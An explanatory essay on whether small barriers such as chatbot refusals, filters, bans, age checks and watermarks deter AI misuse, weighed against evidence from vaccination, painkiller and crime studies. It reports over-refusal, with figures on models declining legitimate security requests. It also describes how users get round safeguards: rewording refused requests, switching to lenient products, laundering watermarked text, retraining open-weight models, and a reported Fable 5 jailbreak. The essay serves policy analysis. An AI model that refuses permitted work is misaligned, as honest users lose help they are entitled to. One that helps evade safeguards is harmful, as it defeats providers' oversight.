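# Small barriers and AI misuse: how much friction stops ordinary users from evading safeguards

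## What a trivial inconvenience is, and how people get round AI safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that an AI provider or platform uses to limit what the public does with AI systems. For example, a chatbot may decline to write a threatening letter, or an app may require proof of age before it opens. Some safeguards prevent misuse, and others only reveal it afterwards. Users can get round most of them in a few minutes for little or no money, and people disagree about whether this makes safeguards useless. A few minutes' trouble may stop a large share of the users who face it, but those it doesn't stop may do most of the harm.

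### The idea of a trivial inconvenience

The idea comes from *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander posted in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Its main example is the Great Firewall, the Chinese government's system for censoring the internet. While visiting China, Alexander easily got past it with a free online proxy, a site that fetches pages on the user's behalf. He thought this didn't trouble the censors, because they only had to make foreign news tiresome enough to reach that few people would bother, and those who did would mostly distrust the government already.

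Rebates are a more everyday example. A shop sells an $800 television with a $200 rebate, but buyers have to fill in a form to collect it, and companies can count on many never doing so. If buyers simply weighed the time against the money, the form should put off only people who value the half-hour it takes at more than $200.

LessWrong's glossary entry *Trivial Inconvenience* defines the term as an inconvenience that takes few resources to overcome but has a disproportionate effect on whether people act. Anyone can time how long it takes to reword a request to a chatbot, but measuring the effect of that delay requires counting how many people give up. If nearly everyone rewords the request and carries on, the barrier is small but doesn't meet the definition.

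Alexander's essay rests on anecdote, and Alexander admitted to knowing of no unifying psychological theory. Alexander suggested loss aversion (people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain) and weakness of will as possible explanations. The examples may not belong together. One concerns people who posted freely on LessWrong but had never emailed an article to the moderators of an older blog, and Alexander conceded that embarrassment had played a part. Readers objected in the comments that a writer may sensibly not want to spend hours on something a moderator may reject, and that Chinese citizens, unlike a tourist, may not know whether it is safe to get round the firewall. Researchers have since measured how many people the firewall stops.

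### Friction, rules, punishment and walls

Friction, prohibition and deterrence by punishment are distinct, but the evidence often doesn't separate them. Friction is any added time, effort, money, knowledge or exposure that an action requires. A prohibition is only a rule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids attempts to circumvent its safeguards, but the rule alone doesn't make circumvention any slower. Deterrence relies on a later penalty that falls only on people who get caught. OpenAI lists the circumvention of access restrictions among its reasons for deactivating accounts, so a person who knows this may hold back even where the trick would take ten seconds.

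Ordinary people cannot get past some barriers at all. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, before mid-2026 the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave its most capable class of models only to a small number of vetted partners, so members of the public could not have gained access however they worded their requests.

Real safeguards combine different deterrents. An identity check, for example, takes effort, exposes the user's name and makes later punishment easier. We can't tell from the number of people who turned back at such a check which of the three deterred them.

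### What an ordinary user meets on the screen

A refusal looks like any other reply, but in it the model declines to do what the user asks and perhaps offers something milder. The text box stays open, so the user can try again. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its training taught it to refuse.

Filters are separate programs that read the request or the answer and intervene. Anthropic distinguishes blocks by filters from refusals by the model itself. What users see varies by product. With Claude Fable 5, they see a notice that the conversation has switched to a less capable model, and the reply carries that model's name. ChatGPT typically either warns that the content may break the rules or gives no answer, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Customers of Amazon's cloud service Bedrock may see the message quoted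 in the title of AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*.

A filter can also act without notifying the user. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a Fable 5 safeguard that had left users to guess why an answer had changed, and made the safeguard visible. A visible block is fairer to honest users, but it also lets people trying to evade the safeguard see when to try something different.

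Many people who trigger a filter want nothing harmful. Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when the company changed which biology requests its filters catch in August, the number that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

Users usually learn that their account has been banned when they try to log in. A ChatGPT customer who lost access in July 2026 copied the message into a forum post, *Account Deactivated*: "You do not have an account because it has been deleted or deactivated." Anthropic still lets banned Claude users log in, to a screen where they can appeal, export their data or delete the account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received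 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. That is about one appeal for every twenty bans, but the figures don't show how many of the other users gave up, because they don't count people who opened a new account or moved to a rival.

Paywalls reserve a feature for paying customers and show other users a list of plans and a form for card details. Companies use them mainly to earn money, but a paywall also works as a safeguard because it adds a price and usually ties the account to a payment card. Similarly, Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests, even when the model has produced nothing, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters.

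Some age checks begin with an estimate of the user's age. ChatGPT bases its estimate on signals such as the topics a person raises and the hours at which they write, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the estimate suggests a minor, the account keeps working but moves to a version for teenagers, and the user gets an email and a prompt to prove their age with a live selfie or an identity document. Claude is for adults only, so Anthropic disables a suspected minor's account and emails the user a link to an outside verifier, which accepts a selfie, a photographed document or a digital identity app, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

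Most adults can complete an age check in minutes, but it can take much longer. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) reported that the check never recognised the poster's face and that the link was due to expire in 28 days.

Watermarks are hidden statistical or digital signals that show content came from a particular AI system. They do not stop anyone from producing content, and they have an effect only if someone later runs a detector. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has required providers to mark the text, images, sound and video their systems generate (Infostart, *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket*, 2026). Claude's text marks apply worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, whereas OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU (Southern,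 *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026).

### Three cheap responses

A person who runs into one of these safeguards has three obvious ways to get past it. The descriptions below give rough estimates, not measurements, of the effort each takes an ordinary user.

| Response | Time | Money | Knowledge | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in other words | Seconds or minutes per try | Usually none | Little for a mild refusal, far more for a well-defended filter | A warning or a ban, since every try sits on the same account |
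| Switch product | Minutes for a new account, hours to set up a model at home | From nothing to a subscription or a powerful computer | Which product allows the request | An unfamiliar service may mishandle data or payments |
| Pass the output through another model | A few minutes, with rereading | Usually none | That a mark may exist, and that rewriting weakens it | New errors, and a mark that may survive |

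Honest users are also supposed to reword blocked requests. Anthropic tells users that editing a message blocked by Fable 5 before retrying often helps. A nurse clarifying a question leaves much the same record as a poisoner disguising one, a block followed by an altered request, so a count that treats retries as attempted misuse will include both.

The hours in the table's second row are for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. People can use these models without going through a provider, so account bans and a company's own filters don't apply.

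People who use a second model to rewrite watermarked text can seldom check whether this removed the watermark. Anthropic has so far opened its text detector only to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational bodies, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes access that starts with researchers. The second model may also add its own watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word.

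### Circumvention, displacement and giving up

Circumvention means getting past a safeguard while still using the protected product, for example by rewording a request until the same chatbot answers it. Laundering a text through a second model also counts, since the user keeps what the first model wrote. Displacement means moving to another product or method after being blocked, whether or not it involves AI. For example, a student who pays a human ghostwriter after a chatbot refuses has been displaced. The give-up rate is the share of blocked people who neither circumvent the safeguard nor move elsewhere.

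That rate alone doesn't measure how much harm is prevented. If an honest biologist gives up, the safeguard has hindered legitimate work without preventing any harm. Some people also settle for a less capable model, as when a Fable 5 user accepts the weaker model's answer. The benefit then depends on how much weaker that model is at the task.

How many people give up depends on how determined they are. A casual user would misuse a tool if it were easy but has no strong or lasting aim. A determined actor will spend time, money or skill to reach a harmful goal. Anthropic's biology post describes people near the determined end of this scale, who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Most people fall somewhere in between, and their determination changes. A teenager who wants a cruel picture of a classmate for a laugh may drop the idea at the first refusal, but may spend a whole evening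 on it after a quarrel. A friend who shares a trick for getting round the safeguard also makes misuse more likely, even if the user's motives stay the same, because the user no longer has to work out the trick alone.

### Two cases

Until recently, the main risk for a student who handed in a chatbot's essay was an AI-text detector, software that estimates from style, without a watermark, whether AI wrote a text. Its verdicts are uncertain. Infostart argues that the new watermarks make it much riskier to paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, but that even slight rewriting makes the pattern practically vanish. Anthropic is more cautious about its own watermark, saying that light editing probably leaves some of it and a complete rewrite removes it. The company has an interest in its watermark seeming hard to remove, but it also has the watermark's key and can test how well it survives editing.

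The definitions fit this case less neatly than they fit a refusal. A watermark lets the student generate the essay but puts them at risk of punishment later, and the only friction is the work of removing the mark. Reworking the text is circumvention, and choosing an unmarked model in advance resembles displacement, but a student who submits the marked essay and hopes not to be caught has done neither and has not given up cheating. For watermarks, then, the useful number is the share of people who leave the mark in place, which measures how much misuse a detector could reveal. How much misuse the mark prevents depends instead on how many students write the essay themselves for fear of being caught.

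A fraudster who needs to write a thousand messages to strangers faces ordinary refusals, which are an obstacle because of the volume. If each message draws a refusal that takes two minutes to talk round, a thousand messages take 33 hours. If an hour's search instead turns up a method or an open-weight model that works every time, the added time falls to less than four seconds a message. The delay a refusal causes therefore depends on whether the fraudster has to get round it for every message or only once.

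Generating many messages also makes a user easier to detect. OpenAI lists spam, phishing and abnormal usage among the grounds for an account warning, and a thousand similar messages give its monitoring far more evidence than one essay does. The fraudster therefore has more reason than the student to fear a ban, and that is a reason to switch to a model that no company monitors. A fraudster need not be unusually determined. Someone may try fraud only because a chatbot makes it easy, and give up after the second refusal. But a fraudster who does persist is counted in a give-up rate as one person who was not stopped, the same as someone who wanted a single message.

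## The view that small barriers stop most misuse

People who defend imperfect safeguards usually argue that most people who might misuse a chatbot are casual users who care little about the result, so a barrier that a fraudster could get round in an afternoon still stops everyone unwilling to spend that long. Much of the evidence for this view comes from outside computing, because health officials and police forces were studying the effects of small obstacles long before chatbots existed.

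### A scale from automatic to impossible

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the view its most general form in *Levels of Friction* (2025), which builds on Scott Alexander's essay about trivial inconveniences. Mowshowitz places activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers things that happen by default, or that someone requires or heavily subsidises. Level 1 covers things that are legal, widely advertised and almost effortless. Things at level 2 are available and mostly safe to get, but annoying. Things at level 3 are illegal or tricky, perhaps with some risk of legal trouble or lost status. At level 4, where Mowshowitz puts murder, society tries to stop people and ruins the lives of those who go ahead. At level 5, where he puts terrorism, society will do almost anything to prevent the act. Level 6 covers things that are physically impossible.

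An activity's level depends only partly on the law. Building a house is legal, but Mowshowitz thinks enough obstacles can push it to level 3 or even 4 in practice. By the same reasoning, a request moves from level 1 to level 2 if a chatbot that used to grant it at once now grants it only after two rewordings.

The first of the 14 principles in Mowshowitz's essay is that more friction is bad by default, because paperwork and phone calls keep people from doing useful things. The main exception is antisocial acts. Mowshowitz wants these at level 2 or higher, and at a higher level than the decent alternative, because when the wrong thing is slightly more annoying than the right thing, "a lot more people will choose the right path". Mowshowitz would keep AI use at level 1 unless it creates catastrophic risks. A filter that stops honest biologists as often as dishonest ones does badly by this standard,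 since it makes the right path just as annoying as the wrong one.

The essay's main example is sports betting, which in Mowshowitz's account America recently moved from level 2 to level 1. Betting apps and their advertisements spread widely, participation rose sharply, and Mowshowitz considers the evidence that this was a mistake very strong. Mowshowitz would restrict betting to physical locations and accept that some people would evade the rules with a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), because the aim is to protect people who would never have gone looking for a bet. The example is hard to use as evidence about friction, though, because companies began promoting betting heavily at the same time as it became easier. We can't tell from the growth in gambling how much the trip to a betting counter had been preventing.

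Mowshowitz applies the argument to serious offenders too. He says complete protection against a sufficiently determined fraudster or thief costs far too much, so it is better to add enough friction that they don't bother. This claim is stronger than the one about casual gamblers, and it needs evidence that people who look determined will sometimes give up.

### Products and technologies

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a 2023 essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, had applied similar reasoning to chatbots. Researchers were finding one jailbreak after another, and some commentators took this as a reason to pause AI development. The essay is about model alignment, a term it uses for changes to the model itself. The main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers train a model to produce more of the kind of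 answers that human judges prefer.

The first of the essay's three claims is that alignment had largely solved the problem of chatbots producing offensive text for users who hadn't asked for it. Earlier models did this so readily that companies could hardly sell them to the public. Users could still jailbreak the newer models, but they no longer did so by accident.

Supporters of the second claim concede nearly everything critics say about determined actors. A government can train its own model. A scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the alignment from an open-weight model, and by 2023 such models were good enough for scams and disinformation. The paper calls alignment pointless against such people and favors protecting the things they attack, such as social media and software.

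The third claim is about everyone else, for example a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. It relies on the paper's observation that "regular people use products, not technologies". A teenager has neither the time nor the expertise to install an open-weight model and tinker with it, and uses an app instead. The company behind the app can add other defences by withholding settings that weaken the model's training, scanning for known jailbreaks and blocking repeat offenders. These defences don't have to be perfect. The paper compares them to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage, rather than to software security, where one failure can be a catastrophe.

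Parts of the essay are out of date. Its analysis excludes filters that run as separate programs, which now do much of the blocking that users of Claude or ChatGPT encounter. The essay also warns that the comparison with content moderation might fail as AI systems gain autonomy. The comparison fits a chatbot that writes an insulting message much better than a system that carries out a long task by itself.

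The third claim, that misuse is limited because regular people use products, depends partly on which products are available. In the essay, a person has to install the unrestricted model. If a company offers a permissive model as an ordinary app, the teenager can switch to it without learning anything, and relying on products then makes misuse easy. The claim can therefore stop being true even if users don't change.

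### Why a few minutes' trouble can matter

The simplest explanation is that a small barrier can have a large effect wherever many people have only a weak motive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thousand people think of asking a chatbot for a humiliating picture of a colleague. Six hundred would spend at most a minute on it, three hundred would spend ten minutes, and a hundred would spend a whole evening. A barrier that takes two minutes to get round would stop six hundred of them, even if they were all perfectly rational. This doesn't explain Alexander's rebates, where people pass up $200 to avoid filling in a form.

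Limited attention explains more of those cases. People do what is in front of them rather than weighing every option, and anything that requires a separate step competes for attention with everything else they have to do that day. Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond good intentions*, review research on why people fail to do what they mean to do, and they point to procrastination, forgetting and the lack of a concrete plan. In one survey they cite, 70% of women who had intended to examine themselves for signs of breast cancer, but hadn't, said they forgot.

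A small barrier can be a large one for people who don't know how to get around it. A workaround might take two minutes for someone who knows it, but a person who has never heard of it sees only a refusal and may assume that nothing more can be done. Researchers who time a workaround are therefore measuring the effort it takes people who, like them, already know it.

Delay can stop people from acting on impulse. Someone who badly wants something at eleven at night may not want it the next morning, so a barrier that lasts until then can stop them for good, but a ten-second barrier probably won't.

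A refusal also removes an excuse. A first request can pass for curiosity or a joke, but someone who disguises the same request after a refusal knows what they are doing. Narayanan and colleagues argue that because jailbreaking is deliberate, developers bear less of the blame for what follows. Some of that blame presumably falls on users, and a few of them will feel responsible. Mowshowitz notes that some people, though fewer than should, refuse on principle to lie or break rules, and many jailbreaks involve lying to the chatbot. This is the least tested part of the argument, because the best studies from other fields concern acts where such an excuse matters little.

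These explanations lead to different predictions about when a barrier will work. People with weak motives should stay away for as long as it is in place. People who don't know a way round it will come back once a friend shows them one. Someone acting on impulse will be stopped only if getting round the barrier takes longer than the impulse lasts.

### Maps, plans and vaccinations

The best-known experiment on small obstacles concerned tetanus injections at Yale University. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how much fear they aroused in students and whether the students received a specific plan for getting the injection. As Rogers and colleagues describe it, students in the plan group looked through their weekly schedule and chose a time to stop by the health centre. They also got a list of times when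 injections were available and a campus map showing the building. Of these final-year students, 28% had the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information about it.

Fear made students more favourable to the injection and more likely to say they would get it, but the level of fear made no difference to how many went. A plan made it easier to go, though students acted on it only if the message had also aroused some fear.

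If the plan and the map only removed obstacles, those obstacles had been stopping about nine in ten of the students who were willing to go (25 of every 28).

Later and larger trials found much smaller effects. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, studied 3,272 employees of an American utility company, who all received a letter listing the times and places of free flu clinics at work. In the control group, 33.1% had the vaccine, compared with 37.1% of employees whose letter also asked them to write down a date and time. Asking for a date alone had no clear effect. By the same calculation as before, the lack of a plan had been stopping about one willing employee in nine. The prompt worked better at sites where the clinic ran for a single day, adding roughly eight to ten percentage points, perhaps because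 employees who forgot that day had no other chance to attend.

A test of the map gave an even smaller figure. In *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions*, Baskin (2018) randomly assigned 30,748 students and staff at an American university to receive one of twelve versions of an email about free flu vaccination. With the standard email, 32.5% got vaccinated. Adding a campus map raised the rate by about two percentage points, which suggests that not having one had stopped about one willing person in eighteen. Every version already linked to a fuller list of places and times, so the map saved the reader a click at most. A raffle for $100 gift cards and reminders of how unpleasant flu is made no measurable difference.

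The later figures are smaller partly because the comparison groups had less left to overcome. Milkman and colleagues gave everyone the times and places and tested only the prompt to plan. Still, the later trials are the better guide to the effect of the last small inconvenience, which stopped a minority of willing people in those trials.

These results are also hard to apply to misuse. The experiments made good deeds easier, whereas safeguards make bad ones harder, and the rewards come at different times. According to Rogers and colleagues, people procrastinate over beneficial acts that bring no instant gratification. Vaccination is a chore with a distant benefit, but someone who wants a cruel picture can enjoy it immediately. That person also has the text box open already and is unlikely to forget what they were doing.

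### A limit on painkiller packs

Britain's limits on sales of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) are closer to a safeguard, because they put friction in the way of a harmful act and people could get round them. In September 1998 the government limited the size of the packs that shops and pharmacies could sell, to reduce deaths from overdoses. Retailers also agreed to voluntary limits on each purchase (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*). A London study three years later found that 46% of the people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought the drug in ways that went against the spirit of the law (cited in Buckley and Gunnell, 2007, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*).

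Deaths still fell after the law took effect. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, compared the deaths recorded in England and Wales up to the end of 2009 with the number expected if the trend before the law had continued. They found 43% fewer deaths, a reduction of 765 over about eleven years. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would not have risen without the law, gave a reduction of 36%.

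Researchers disagree about how much of this the law caused. Morgan and colleagues compared the six years before the law with the six years after and found that paracetamol deaths had dropped from 212 a year to 154. But deaths from some other drugs and from other kinds of suicide had also fallen, so they saw little evidence that the law was responsible. Buckley and Gunnell replied that each of those other declines might have its own cause. For instance, the law also covered aspirin, and doctors had begun to prescribe safer antidepressants. The pair also acknowledged that two Scottish studies had found no change, and called the overall effect far more modest than people had hoped. Gunnell later led the evaluation that produced the 43% figure. It used a longer run of data and found a sudden drop at the time of the law that other drug deaths did not show. But the drop disappeared when the researchers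 moved the starting point back nine months to allow for packs that had changed early. The law probably saved lives, but how many is uncertain.

A barrier can stop even someone who seems very determined, such as a person taking an overdose, because a strong intention may not last long. One reason for the law was that many patients had told researchers that they acted on impulse and used medicine they already had at home. When Gunnell and colleagues interviewed 60 hospital patients years later, most said that they had used paracetamol because it was readily available.

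The law seems to have worked mainly by reducing the harm from overdoses, not by making people give up. At the one Oxford hospital where Gunnell and colleagues could count non-fatal paracetamol overdoses, the yearly average was 567 before the law and about 602 afterwards, so the law would have looked like a failure if judged by how many people gave up. But Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found that large paracetamol overdoses became 20% less common in the second and third years after the law. They also found that overdoses of ibuprofen, another painkiller, increased with little or no effect on deaths, so some people had probably switched to a less dangerous drug.

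A small barrier helps less when a person's distress returns. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a 2026 Australian study, supports smaller packs as a way to limit the harm of impulsive overdoses, but concludes that they will probably do little about repeated ones. For those, it recommends care after the patient leaves hospital.

Gunnell and colleagues could not estimate how many people turned to other methods. Total suicides fell over the same period, which suggests that not everyone did, but that decline probably also had other causes. A stronger hint comes from Sri Lanka, where Buckley and Gunnell report that the total suicide rate halved over the ten years in which the country banned a few highly lethal pesticides. If everyone had turned to something equally deadly, the total would not have halved. However, a ban is a much higher barrier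 than a smaller packet, so this case is better evidence about substitution than about trivial inconveniences.

### Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics of locks, lighting and similar measures object that a burglar who can't enter one house will rob another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situation in which it happened. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. It had in 26% of them, while in 27% crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

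The 26% is a share of observations, not of offenders who went elsewhere, and an observation counts the same whether a few offenders moved or nearly all of them did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Some burglars may also have switched to a crime that no evaluator thought to look for, such as telephone fraud, and the data would then count their burglaries as prevented.

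Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits*, reviewed police work concentrated on small areas and also concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies in larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon there too. But police officers threaten arrest as well as adding inconvenience, so these two reviews test deterrence at least as much as friction.

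Together, the crime studies undermine the assumption that offenders have a fixed amount of crime to commit and will commit it somewhere. Much crime seems to depend on a nearby opportunity. This supports Mowshowitz's claim that friction can deter some people who look determined, although the studies don't show how many of those people are professional thieves.

### When another product is a click away

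The obvious objection is that all these cases involve physical acts with few substitutes. A deterred burglar has to find another house and risk being seen there, while a chatbot user who is refused can paste the same request into another chatbot.

One of Mowshowitz's own principles, to pay attention to relative friction as well as absolute friction, partly supports the objection. If a user needs ten minutes to get past one product's refusal but only one minute to get a rival product to do the same task, the refusal adds at most one minute of trouble. No company can make misuse much harder overall than it is with the most permissive competing product, unless its own product is much better at the task or its users don't know about the competitor.

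Those two exceptions may cover a lot of people. Narayanan and colleagues were relying on the second when they said that regular people use products, and plenty of casual users probably know one or two chatbots and don't know which others are more lenient. The first exception resembles what happened with painkillers. Paracetamol had substitutes, often on the same shelf, and some people used them, but the most convenient one happened to be less dangerous. Sending people to another AI product likewise prevents harm if that product does the harmful task badly, but not if it does the task equally well.

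Friction doesn't require distance. The map in Baskin's experiment saved readers only a click, not any walking, and vaccinations still rose by two percentage points, though an effect that size is far from stopping most people. The larger effects in the physical cases came partly from delays that a refusal doesn't impose. A clinic or shop may be closed, which gives an impulse time to fade, whereas a user can try again immediately after a chatbot refuses. Temporarily locking the account after several blocked requests would be closer to the physical cases, provided the user didn't already have a second account or app open.

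## The view that easily evaded safeguards protect little

Critics of easily evaded safeguards can accept that most people give up quickly, because their concern is with the people who don't. They reason in four steps:

1. A few determined people cause the gravest harm.
2. Those people will pay a small cost to get what they want.
3. When one product refuses, they can turn to another that has no such safeguard.
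4. The safeguard therefore mostly burdens honest users and makes the public feel safer than it is.

The steps come from different people, some of whom want stronger safeguards, not fewer.

### A few people with strong motives

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan helped write the 2023 essay that credits consumer products with stopping casual misuse, but they are also leading critics of relying on safeguards. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they oppose government limits on what AI companies may release, partly because such limits deprive the public of useful tools in order to stop "a small number of bad actors". In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly write that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill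 nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious users are a concern.

This view is plausible for weapons and large frauds, where one success can hurt thousands of people. But it rests on how severe each act is and leaves open how much harm many casual users do in total.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses is "unlikely to give up and walk away" and will probably try several others. It describes what follows as a race, in which the attacker may find a weak model, but may also settle for something less harmful or attract the attention of security staff. So even in this account a refusal does some good, since every further attempt takes time and risks exposure.

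Skilled people could evade safeguards easily in 2025. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers who had ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. That figure measures how well attacks work, but a real criminal may not know the attacks or may stop after the second try.

### Somewhere else to go

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between companies. A person blocked by one model could therefore look for another that will help. For anyone willing to do so, the weakest safeguard matters much more than the strongest, as Mowshowitz's principle of relative friction implies.

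Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to deal with. A model's training to refuse is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Scott Alexander, whose essay on trivial inconveniences started this discussion, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that a developer can train an open-weight model not to hack, but anyone can retrain it to hack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that open-weight models altered in this way have almost no guardrails.

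A company that has released a model's files can't recall them. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues call this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated malicious users can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere.

The substitutes are also nearly as good. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, Alexander puts them about six months behind, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap is a few months at most. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that a better harness, the ordinary software that steers a model and gives it tools, can give other models abilities similar to Fable's. His example is a company in Prague that used a much smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to match the few cybersecurity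 feats of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model that outsiders could verify.

A six-month gap still gives some protection, because at any given time the newest abilities are available only in closed models with safeguards. Schneier accepts that the delay might be useful if people used it to prepare. It helps most where defenders can fix the weakness in the meantime, for instance by patching software. It doesn't prevent harms that don't require the newest model, such as abusive messages.

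Critics can also take the argument from substitutes too far. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each new release is judged harmless because the previous one was almost as capable, then no release will ever be judged harmful, however dangerous models become.

Gomes adds that restrictions may make matters worse by moving people from monitored services to unmonitored ones. Part of the evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that some employees evade such bans. But one such employee is enough to put an organisation in the 69%, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the others complied.

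### What honest users pay

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured the burden on honest users in 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such terms. The model whose developer put most emphasis on safety refused 19.5% of requests, and the open-source model refused 6.6%. A defender who chooses the more careful product therefore gets less help, while an attacker using an altered open-weight model may meet no refusals.

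Anthropic acknowledges that the same scan for software flaws can help a defender or precede an attack, and says it therefore does not intend to block all cybersecurity work.

The critics' case is in tension with itself, because if a determined attacker can easily get around a refusal by rewording the request, a determined defender should be able to as well. Honest professionals do have more to lose from an account ban, and may not want to disguise a legitimate request. Still, much of the burden probably falls on honest people who were only mildly interested, such as a student who wonders how a virus works and drops the question after one refusal.

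The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was much more disruptive. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the US government barred foreigners from using the model three days after its release, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security experts and executives protested in an open letter that the move could slow the people who fix software. Mozilla, for example, had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after finding them with Mythos.

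A shutdown is more than a trivial inconvenience, so the episode is weak evidence of how much ordinary refusals inconvenience users. But it suggests that officials can respond to an easily evaded safeguard by imposing something much more restrictive, a risk that critics seldom mention.

There is less evidence for the claim that weak safeguards give false assurance. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from patching and infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a society that relied on restricting access would be unprepared if a technical breakthrough made capable models cheap to train. Both are predictions, and neither work shows a government or company neglecting other defences because it relied on a chatbot's refusals.

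It is hard to say how much trust refusals deserve. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence is limited on how well safeguards work across real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. This uncertainty is a good reason neither to rely on safeguards for anything critical nor to dismiss them as useless.

### Misuse that never meets a refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. This argument would apply even if nobody could jailbreak a model. They compare making an AI model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things.

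Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's emails trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The malicious content is all on the linked web page, which the fraudster never shows the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would make it useless to everyone else who wants one written.

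The same problem arises with disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory biology. A model also has no way to determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

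In these cases the safeguard adds no friction, because the user never has to evade anything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions would require extensive access to personal information, which would create new security risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about monitoring than about refusals. A company that reviews an account after hundreds of requests has far more information than a model has when it responds to one, and they think the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Monitoring and bans are safeguards too, so their argument applies mainly to refusals. Monitoring also gives closed models an advantage, since nobody can review the requests of people who run a model on their own computers.

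Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They argue that models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A model can't verify whether an adult shown nude has consented, but they consider a blanket refusal a worthwhile tradeoff because refusing to make any nude images burdens honest users much less than refusing to write any emails.

### What the critics want instead

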